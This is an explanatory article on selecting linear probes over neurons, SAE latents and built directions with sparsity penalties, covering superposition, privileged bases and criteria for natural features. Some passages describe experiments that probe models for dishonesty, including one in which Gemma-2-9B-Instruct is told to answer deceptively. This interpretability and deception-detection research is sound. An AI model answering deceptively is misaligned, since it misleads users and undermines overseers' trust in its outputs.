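# Choosing natural features among many candidate linear probes with sparsity penalties

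## Why a choice among probes is needed

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict a labelled property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is in French. Researchers use probes to learn what information a network holds and where. However, many different probes usually fit the same labels about equally well while relying on different parts of the network. To claim that a particular unit represents French, a researcher therefore needs a reason besides fit to choose one probe over the others.

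A common way to choose among the probes that fit is to prefer one that uses few inputs. A sparsity penalty builds this preference into training by raising the loss for the weights the probe uses. Researchers hope that the remaining inputs are natural features, meaning that a person can say what they respond to, that they reappear when someone repeats the analysis, and that the network itself uses them.

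### Activations, directions and probes

For every input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Two of these vectors matter most here in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The first is the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The second is inside each multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The block multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The numbers just after the nonlinear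 function are the activations of the block's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.

Many researchers work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in such a space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) gives an example from vision, where an image network's vector for an elephant plus its vector for a pink ball is close to its vector for a picture of both.

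A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b, with the answer "yes" when the score is above zero.

A probe's weights also form a vector, so a trained probe is itself a direction, but it need not be the direction along which the network stores the concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a successful probe establishes that a flat boundary separates the classes, but does not guarantee that one consistent direction leads from one value of the concept to another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost at right angles, although the two must nearly line up if both have lengths close to 1.

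### Three pools of candidates

A probe can assign weights to things other than raw activations. Any direction or unit that may receive a weight is a candidate, and the candidates together form the candidate pool. Three kinds of pool are common.

A network's neurons are available without extra training, but there are many of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons. Researchers often probe one layer at a time to reduce the number they consider at once.

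Getting latents requires training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It reconstructs the first network's activations from a large dictionary of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. The dictionary can be far larger than the layer it describes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

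The last kind of pool consists of directions that a researcher builds from labelled examples. One method subtracts the mean activation of examples without a concept from the mean of examples with it. Another trains one probe per concept and keeps its weight vector, which researchers who study image networks call a concept activation vector. A researcher with vectors for "stripes", "grass" and "fur" could test which of them predict a new label such as "zebra". The directions in this pool already have names, but they only cover concepts that somebody thought to label, and each direction is itself a probe with the same ambiguity that this section describes.

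### Why fit leaves the choice open

Suppose two candidates, *a* and *b*, take equal values on every training example. A probe with weights (1, 0) relies on *a* alone, one with (0, 1) relies on *b* alone, and one with (0.5, 0.5) averages them. All three give the same score on every training example, as does any other pair of weights that sums to 1. But on a new input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, their scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. The training data has no examples where *a* and *b* differ, so it provides no evidence about which score is right.

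Ties can occur even without exact duplicates. When the number of candidates *d* is larger than the number of examples *n*, there are at least *d* − *n* independent ways to change the weights without changing any training score. With 100 examples and 4,096 candidates, there are at least 3,996.

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, for 148 object concepts, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no probes, separated the training images perfectly for all 148. Without a penalty, the training loss then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always lowers it further, and the direction in which the weights grow depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent converges towards the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, a popular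 optimiser that scales the update of each weight separately, reached markedly different solutions.

Testing on held-out images does not settle which probe to choose either. In a second experiment, they collected images that a concept's probe had wrongly classified as positive and trained a new probe with those errors as its positive examples. The new probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any images of horses. Across the concepts, the new probes scored 74% on held-out images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The weight vectors of the new and ordinary probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. The experiment used one layer of one network and little data. More examples would remove many of the exact ties, but near-ties between correlated candidates would remain, and a gap of seven points is weak evidence for deciding which probe represents the concept.

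### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

A dense probe can put weight on every activation, while a *k*-sparse probe has at most *k* non-zero weights. The candidates with non-zero weights are the probe's support. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained *k*-sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven language models, for more than 100 properties of text. With *k* = 1, the probe uses a single neuron, which a person can inspect. They also argue that a probe with so few weights has little capacity to memorise patterns that merely accompany the property.

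In the toy case, the number of non-zero weights is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5), so penalizing that number rules out the mixture but leaves *a* and *b* tied. The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 1 for all three, so it can't distinguish between them when the candidates are exact copies. The L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is lowest for the mixture (0.5 against 1), which is why dense probes tend to spread their weight. L1 begins to favor some probes over others when one candidate can replace several. If a further candidate *c* always equals *a* + *b*, a probe can obtain the score *a* + *b* from *a* and *b* with a penalty of 2, or from *c* with a penalty of 1.

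Preferring the sparse probe assumes that the network concentrates the concept in a few members of the pool, so the sparse probe may not be the true one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose not to make this assumption. An L1 penalty amounts to a prior belief about how the weights are distributed, and they point out that nobody generally knows the distribution for real concepts. The assumption seems more plausible for some pools than for others.

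"Sparse" has two meanings in this literature. A sparse probe uses few candidates in total, which is the meaning relevant to the choice among probes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has few latents active on any one input, though it may use its entire dictionary over a whole corpus. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, uses SAEs chosen to have about 100 active latents per input, a number that papers call the SAE's L0. The number of candidates in a probe and the L0 vary independently. A dense probe can put weight on every latent of such an SAE, and a 1-sparse probe can use a single neuron that is active on nearly every word.

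### Sparsity depends on the axes

The direction (1, 1)/√2 in a plane has length 1 and points midway between the axes. Both of its weights are non-zero, at about 0.71 each, so its L1 length is about 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one of them lies along this direction, its coordinates become (1, 0), with one non-zero weight and an L1 length of 1. Its ordinary (L2) length is 1 in both systems, so an L2 penalty does not change.

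The effect grows with dimension. A unit vector spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 non-zero weights and an L1 length of 64. If one of the axes pointed along the vector, both numbers would drop to 1. A concept is therefore sparse only relative to a particular pool. A sparse probe on raw coordinates makes sense only if there is some reason for the network's features to line up with those coordinates.

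*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows that in a purely linear network f(x) = xW₁W₂, one can insert a rotation O and its inverse between the matrices, f(x) = xW₁OO⁻¹W₂. This changes the intermediate coordinates but not the output. A nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately prevents this. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns it into (0, 0). The axes on which the function acts, one per neuron, are therefore special, and researchers call them a privileged basis.

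Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of coordinates matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that are enough for the model to make a verb agree with its subject when every other unit is held at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller among MLP activations, just after the nonlinearity, than among the outputs of the same blocks, one matrix later. The experiment traced the model's behaviour and did not train any probes.

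The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the stream together with all the matrices that interact with it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found coordinates with extreme values that an arbitrary basis would not produce. It provisionally attributed these to Adam, whose coordinate-by-coordinate updates favour the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears when plain gradient descent replaces Adam.

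Single residual coordinates seem to be only slightly better than arbitrary directions, which is a weak reason to choose them as probes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single residual coordinates between pairs of language models. The average correlation was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the gap appeared in all twelve pairs. The best rotation they could find did far better than either. They also fitted dense probes for linguistic properties and found the weights more concentrated in the native axes than in rotated ones. Two other papers from 2026 support the theory that the residual stream has no privileged axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points, and finds their residual axes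 related by what looks like a random rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches but not in the residual stream. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a gap of 0.02 is small enough to be consistent with axes that are approximately random.

### Superposition, and why researchers turned to SAEs

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but the neuron may not have a single meaning. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

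The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced it in tiny networks, one of which had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was only rarely active, it represented additional ones at oblique angles. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

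A concept may have no neuron of its own, which is a problem for a sparse probe on neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this in early layers, where combinations of polysemantic neurons represent compound words such as "social security". In middle layers they found neurons that seem dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, though they don't claim that any neuron is conclusively monosemantic.

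SAEs are meant to recover the oblique directions so that they can serve as the candidates. The encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which yields one non-negative value per latent. The decoder reconstructs the vector by summing fixed directions, one per latent, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the latents' values. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) describes a common alternative, TopK, which keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. A probe can then use the latents' values as inputs instead of the neurons' activations.

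Klindt and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of their data only up to a linear transformation, which leaves the axes undetermined. They add that sparse coding can then identify the right axes if the features are rarely active. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and the sparsity penalty also causes defects in the latents it produces.

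Neurons are also still candidates. With a better method for scoring each unit's influence, Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect results on verb agreement from about 200 neurons, a set as sparse as the one they got with SAE latents. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes up Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If so, some neurons that researchers dismissed have a meaning that nobody had noticed.

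The candidate pool, the examples and the penalty each limit what a sparse probe can find, and these limits determine the order of the work. A researcher first states what would make a candidate count as natural, before favouring any candidate. The researcher then chooses the examples and the candidate pool, then the penalty, and then how sparse the probe should be. Finally, the researcher tests the selected candidates on new data and by intervening inside the network.

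## What counts as a natural feature

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is, so no single test shows whether a candidate is a natural one. Gurnee and colleagues use the word for a property of the input that most people would recognise. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), a feature is a part of the network, such as a direction or an SAE latent, that a person can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, and adds that one concept may have several such structures. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about whether neurons, directions or parts of circuits are the right level of analysis.

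Whether a candidate counts as a natural feature can depend on the definition. If a neuron fires on French text but deleting it doesn't change the network's output, it is a feature under a definition that requires only an understandable component, but not under one that also requires causal relevance. It is more useful to report which of several criteria a candidate meets than to apply a single definition. Six criteria are common: a person can name the candidate and it responds to one thing, it matches the concept in both precision and recall, it reappears when the analysis is repeated, it holds on new kinds of input, it shortens the description of the activations, and changing it changes the network's behaviour as predicted.

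### Naming a candidate

A short list of selected candidates explains little more than a dense weight vector if nobody can say what the candidates respond to. A researcher can test a description of the inputs that activate a candidate by asking someone who has not seen the activations to predict from the description which new inputs will activate it.

The inputs should cover the whole range of activation strengths. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that fires on many unrelated word sequences. In a search of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 of the 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those would have mislabeled the neuron. They also found neurons that each seemed to respond to athletes from one sport. Average activations for each token in the vocabulary showed that most of these neurons responded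 to the sport in general, while the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Defining "one thing" is harder. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is monosemantic if cutlery is a single concept, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that this judgement is currently subjective. A candidate can also fail the naming test because it tracks something real that the reader has no word for.

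### Precision, recall and granularity

Precision and recall make the comparison with a named concept more exact. Precision is the share of the candidate's activations that fall on examples of the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's examples on which the candidate is active. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use both to score proposed interpretations of SAE latents, and combine them in the F1 score:

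F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision and recall are more informative when reported separately than when combined into an F1 score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 words are French. One unit fires on 95 of them and on 285 Spanish and Italian words, so its recall is 0.95 and its precision is 0.25. Another fires on 25 French nouns and nothing else, so its recall is 0.25 and its precision is 1. Both have an F1 of about 0.40, although the first is much broader than "French" and the second is much narrower.

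High recall with low precision suggests a broader concept, but it also fits a polysemantic unit. The false positives help distinguish the two. If they are all Spanish and Italian, the unit may represent Romance languages, whereas a mixture of Spanish, chess notation and phone numbers suggests several unrelated meanings. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower concept, such as is_french_noun when the label was is_french. Averaging activations over whole passages before probing can hide this difference, because nearly every French passage contains nouns. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues checked their French neuron token by token.

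They found both patterns in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they studied. One neuron, located with a probe for passive verbs, fired on every passive verb but also on adjacent prepositions and some other past participles. Another, located with a probe for verbs, fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches its label, but each may match a grammatical category that the researchers did not think to label. A poor score can therefore be a reason to change the label rather than discard the candidate.

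Precision also depends on which negative examples the dataset contains. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. But when Gurnee and colleagues counted its activations in raw text, fewer than half were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The dataset's negative examples were random non-title words, which included too few headings to reveal the error.

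### Stability, new inputs and compression

A candidate that depends on arbitrary details of one analysis probably doesn't reflect a feature of the network. A researcher can check whether the same candidate returns after refitting the probe on resampled data or retraining the SAE from another random seed, or look for a counterpart in a different model.

The last of these is possible even when the models have different numbers of dimensions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of three language models on neutral text, without concept labels, and then used the maps to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. This is good evidence that the concepts can be read from both models in corresponding ways,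 but it does not show that the models share a unit for them, because a linear map usually turns a probe on one coordinate into a probe on many.

Researchers have to hold out entire kinds of input to rule out a cue that similar examples all share, because repeating the analysis on more such examples leaves the cue in place. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes language models for social judgements, trains probes on all but one type of scenario and tests them on the type left out, repeating this eight times. As a control, it also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these stayed near chance. The probes trained on the real labels outperformed a stronger control, a classifier given only the words of the scenario, across most layers in three of the five models. In the other two, the wording may explain much of the result.

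Description length applies to a whole pool of candidates. It is the number of bits needed to specify the dictionary plus, for each input, the bits needed to specify which entries are active, how strongly, and what error remains. A dictionary that captures real regularities should reduce this total. Fel, Kowal and Byun use this criterion in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* to argue for dictionaries whose entries have several dimensions. However, the total depends on the coding scheme, and a regularity can save bits even if people can't name it or the network doesn't use it.

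### Changing the network

The remaining criterion requires an intervention in which a researcher changes the candidate while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as expected from the candidate's proposed meaning.

Makelov and colleagues break this into several tests. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, predicts "Mary" as the next word in prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They first built a dictionary of vectors by hand for the attributes that matter in this task. The vector for "the recipient is Mary", for example, is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. To test sufficiency, they replaced the real activations with sums of dictionary vectors and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. To test necessity, they removed the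 dictionary's contribution and measured how much of the preference disappeared. To test control, they edited one attribute, for example by swapping one name's vector for another's, and checked how the output changed. The hand-built dictionary did well on all three tests, which makes it a benchmark for SAEs. But building it required knowing the relevant attributes in advance, and they call the choice of attributes crucial.

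An intervention can also appear to work because it has broken the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to steer which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. One setting scored 0.276 on the automatic check, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. A causal test therefore needs a check that the output is still intelligible, as well as a comparison with random directions or units.

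### Decodable, represented and used

Much of the disagreement about probes comes from conflating three claims about a concept. A concept is decodable if some probe can recover it from the activations. It is linearly represented if the network adds a fixed vector to the activations in proportion to the concept's value. It is used if the network's later computation depends on it.

Decodability is the weakest of these. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out that high accuracy does not show that the network learned the representation in training, so it includes a network with random weights as a control. Higher scores also do not mean that a concept matters more. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores measure how available each kind of information is, so they do not show that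 speaker identity influences the activations more.

A concept can be decodable without having a vector of its own. If a network has one vector for "red" and another for "triangle", a probe that adds the two and sets a high threshold will detect red triangles, as Gurnee and colleagues note. Conversely, features can have their own vectors even when linear probes cannot read them all accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers a layer that must represent *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. A nonlinear decoder needs only a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*), while a linear decoder needs roughly *k*², up to logarithmic factors. A layer with a number of dimensions between these two could represent every feature linearly, but no set of linear probes could read them all accurately.

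Probe accuracy also doesn't reliably show whether a model uses the information in an activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that correspond to the objects, but replacing the activations there with activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Ranking these activations by probe accuracy would therefore favor the ones with less effect on the answer.

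### Why reading and steering directions differ

Even when a model represents a concept linearly and uses it, the best direction for reading the concept may be a poor one for changing it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* illustrates why with two concepts, and simple numbers can be used to check the reasoning. Suppose a layer with two coordinates represents "cat" by the vector (1, 0) and "happy" by (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then has activations (2, 1). The probe for "cat" must not respond to "happy", so its weights are (1, −1), which give 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The probe for "happy" has weights (0, 1).

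Adding (1, 0) to the activations puts "cat" in the text and changes nothing else. The cat score rises by 1 and the happy score stays the same. Adding the cat probe's own weights, (1, −1), raises the cat score by 2 but lowers the happy score by 1. The second weight is in the probe only to cancel interference from happiness, but adding it to the activations removes happiness from the text.

The same example shows a problem for sparse selection, which is that a probe can be more or less sparse than the vector that represents the concept. The "cat" probe has two non-zero weights, but the "cat" vector has one non-zero entry. The "happy" probe has one non-zero weight, but the "happy" vector has two non-zero entries. A sparse probe can therefore read a concept that the network writes to many coordinates, and a concept written to a single coordinate may need a dense probe.

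For classes that differ in their means, the general version of the argument starts from the mean difference Δμ, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. If Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, the best linear probe for bell-shaped classes with equal covariance has the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ. The inverse covariance reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between these two extremes:

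*w* ∝ (Σ + *c*I)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and the number *c* controls how far the direction moves towards Δμ. For a probe fitted by least squares, these are also the directions that a growing L2 penalty produces.

They tested the directions in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each direction, they measured how well it separated held-out examples and how strongly adding it changed the model's behaviour. They compared steering effects at a fixed level of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, because a direction could otherwise score higher just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The exact position of the best steering direction was less reliable. For sentiment,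 an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56%, but the gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* also finds a gap between separating cases and steering, but a different method steers best. The direction that best separated the cases reached a steering score of only 0.156, while an average of four logistic regression probes, one for each kind of conflict, reached 0.530. So a direction built from probes can steer well, but ranking directions by how well they separate the labels does not identify it.

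### Neurons that predict but barely matter

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in language models that predicted facts about people, including their gender, their occupation and whether they were alive. Deleting these neurons one at a time hardly changed how well the models classified people in these ways.

When deleting a neuron that responds to a fact has no effect, there are two possible explanations. The network may have computed the fact earlier, in which case the neuron is only a readout. Or several neurons may do the same job, in which case the neuron is part of the mechanism but the others compensate when it is missing. Deleting groups of related neurons would help distinguish the two, because if the neurons are redundant, an effect should appear once enough of them are deleted.

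In a model with about 12,000 neurons, setting a single neuron that responds to French text to zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, the same change raised the error on French by only 0.2%. A small effect in a large network is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is irrelevant.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the SAE latents most aligned with a truth probe are also the ones to which the model's answers are most sensitive. They took an existing probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and gave the model factual statements with the instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked the latents by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. The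 top 200 latents in the two rankings had 22 in common. This is far more than the two or three expected by chance, but most of the latents closest to the probe were not among those that mattered most to the model's choice.

Deleting 16 latents near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. Some of this gap comes from how the latents were chosen, because the sensitivity ranking selects them for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap also narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the latents were chosen on one half of the data and deleted on the other.

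In one comparison, they trained a sparse mask with an L1 penalty to reproduce the probe's score from the latents' contributions, which depend on how active each latent is. The top 16 latents from this mask flipped 17.6% of the answers, against 6.1% for the 16 best aligned with the probe. The training did not use the model's answers, so the result suggests that a sparse selection can find influential latents without searching for influence directly. But the mask differs from the alignment ranking in both its penalty and its use of activity, and the experiment does not show which helped. It also covers only one probe in one model.

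### Whether there are natural features to find

A method may fail to find units that meet the criteria because the method is poor or because the network has no such units. How optimistic to be about finding them depends on what one thinks a network's representations are like.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper on how networks fit many features into few dimensions, suggests that a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. On this view, the polysemantic neurons of a small network are compressed versions of the cleaner neurons in a larger one, and picking out single directions is the right goal. But larger networks may not converge on one list of features. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants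 and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, making it less sparse.

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on linear directions, each with a meaning that a person can understand on its own. A complete catalogue of features would then describe the network. There is good evidence that many concepts have linear directions, but critics argue that this evidence does not support the claim about the whole computation.

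The critics object that nothing in the world settles how finely to divide a concept. "Bird" can be one feature or a group of features for species. An SAE with enough latents could give every training example its own latent, which would catalogue the data without explaining anything. They also object that a program needs internal variables, such as a count of completed steps, that correspond to nothing in its input or output. Finally, they point out that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because a deep search favours it, even though no variable holds the reason. If the critics are right, a sparse probe that finds a direction for a concept is still good evidence about that concept, but failing to find one does not show that the network lacks the corresponding ability.

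A more moderate position is that features can be useful without being the units of computation. Suppose a network tracks the tense and number of each verb. A pool of two candidates, "past" and "plural", describes its states accurately, and so does a pool of four candidates, one for each combination, such as "past plural". A probe for "past" needs one candidate from the first pool but two from the second, while a probe for "past plural" needs two from the first but only one from the second. Sparsity therefore favours different pools for different questions and cannot determine which variables the network computes with. The four combinations may still be useful for checking the network's behaviour case by case.

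Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that many concepts are curved sets in several dimensions rather than single directions. The hours of the day could lie on a circle, for example. A direction from midnight to noon would separate those two hours but give 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. the same score, and any other single direction would also give some pairs of times the same score. Their method groups directions into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, they gave each block 16 dimensions and found that most concepts effectively used two to four. In an older image network, neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves at a particular angle turned out to be fragments of one continuous representation.

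If this is common, a penalty on individual candidates will select a few points on the curve without showing that they belong together, and selecting or dropping whole blocks would be better. The evidence comes from the company's own work on vision models, and the company notes that two to four dimensions may reflect the geometry of the three-dimensional scenes in the images. This evidence does not show that concepts in language models have the same form.

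### What sparsity can contribute

A sparse probe mainly helps with naming features, because it leaves few candidate units to inspect. When only one unit remains, the probe's precision and recall describe that unit alone. But the sparsity penalty does not make the unit monosemantic. A neuron that fires on both French and chess notation will look like a French neuron if the dataset contains no chess notation.

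A sparsity penalty could make a probe more or less stable, and better or worse on new kinds of input. A probe with few weights is less able to memorise chance patterns in a sample, but if one candidate tracks a misleading cue, the probe may rely on that cue entirely. The researcher has to refit the probe and test it on held-out kinds of input to tell which. The number of candidates in a probe is weak evidence about description length, because it measures how briefly one can predict a label, while the criterion concerns the activations as a whole. The sparsity of an SAE's latents is more relevant to that criterion.

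A sparsity penalty on a probe cannot test whether the network uses a candidate, because the loss depends only on the candidates' values, the labels and the probe's weights. The loss therefore cannot distinguish candidates with identical values, even when later layers use only one of them. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the activations and run the rest of the network.

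## Preparing the examples and the candidates

Before applying a penalty, a researcher decides which examples to use as negatives, which tokens to read activations from, what units to record them in, and which candidates to leave out. Each decision can change which candidates a sparse probe selects, even though the network stays the same.

### Negative examples

Suppose a researcher is looking for a unit that responds to politicians and uses politicians' names as positive examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe two poor choices of negative examples. If the negatives are all names of other people, a unit that responds to anything political separates the classes as well as a unit for politicians does. If the negatives are random tokens, a unit that responds to any person does almost as well, because few random tokens concern people. The table shows how ideal versions of the three units would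 behave.

| Unit responds to | Politicians' names | Other people's names | Political phrases without names | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| politicians | active | inactive | inactive | rarely active |
| people | active | active | inactive | rarely active |
| anything political | active | inactive | active | rarely active |

Only examples on which two units differ can distinguish them. All three units are active on the positives, so the evidence has to come from the negatives. For each broader property that all the positives share, the negatives should include examples that have the property but lack the concept. For politicians, these near-misses are other people's names and phrases such as "The Democratic Party".

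Varied positive examples help distinguish the target feature from narrower ones. For a politician feature, the positives should include mayors as well as senators, because a unit for senators is inactive on the names of mayors. For a similar reason, Gurnee and colleagues let each name occur at most three times in a dataset, which kept neurons for individual people from dominating the result.

Some concepts have obvious near-misses to use as negative examples. For verb tenses, the negatives were other verbs. For each compound, such as "social security", the dataset had 2,000 passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending in a different first word followed by its second word, so neither word alone is enough to identify the compound.

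Near-misses rule out only the rivals that a researcher thought of. On the compound-word data, many single neurons separated the classes almost perfectly, but in a wider range of text the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Random negatives partly guard against this, so it makes sense to mix the two kinds. For mathematical notation features that have a natural opposite, such as numerators, Gurnee and colleagues took half of the negatives from the opposite and half at random.

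Even a good mixture of examples does not have the same proportions as ordinary text. Suppose a unit is active on 95% of positives and 0.5% of negatives. Its precision is 99.5% in a dataset with equal numbers of each, but only 16% in running text where the concept occurs on one token in 1,000. The researcher therefore has to count the unit's activations in ordinary text as well. Such a count showed that the neuron for paper titles fired mostly on other headings.

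The number of negatives matters most when positives are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative. With one to ten positives, using all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of matching the number of positives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero. For spam probes trained with few positives, the gain was only 0.012 when they were tested on text messages instead of emails, so part of the benefit may be specific to the email dataset.

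With such uneven classes, the loss needs weights that make both classes count equally. Otherwise a probe trained on 10 positives and 1,750 negatives could be 99.4% accurate on its training data by labeling every example negative.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also removed examples that the model misclassified. For spam, they asked the model whether each email was spam and kept only the emails for which it favoured the correct answer. A spam email that the model misclassifies is poor evidence of how the model represents spam. However, the filter removes hard cases, so a probe's accuracy on the remaining emails probably overstates its accuracy on all email.

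### Which tokens to use

A language model has a separate activation vector for every token, but labels often describe whole passages, so the researcher can use one token's activations or combine those of several. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 on a single token in the middle of a 100-token passage and 0 elsewhere, and another has an activation of 1 on every token. Their means are 0.1 and 1, their maxima are 10 and 1, and their values on the last token are 0 and 1. The second latent is stronger by the mean and the last token, while the first is stronger by the maximum.

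The mean suits properties of a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues used it for natural and programming languages, and skipped the first 50 tokens of each code file, which often contain licences and other boilerplate. But the mean dilutes brief signals and, as with the French nouns, doesn't show which tokens activated a unit.

The maximum preserves brief signals, but it depends on passage length. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens has a 10% chance of firing at least once in 10 tokens and an 87% chance in 200. If the positive passages are longer than the negative ones, this latent will predict the label despite being unrelated to the concept.

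Using only the last token avoids having to combine activations from different tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, mostly using the last token because the model has processed the whole passage by then. But a latent that fired earlier may be inactive there, and the last token is often a punctuation mark, which can introduce a misleading cue. For names, Gurnee and colleagues used only surname tokens, which weakens the influence of first names when the label is gender.

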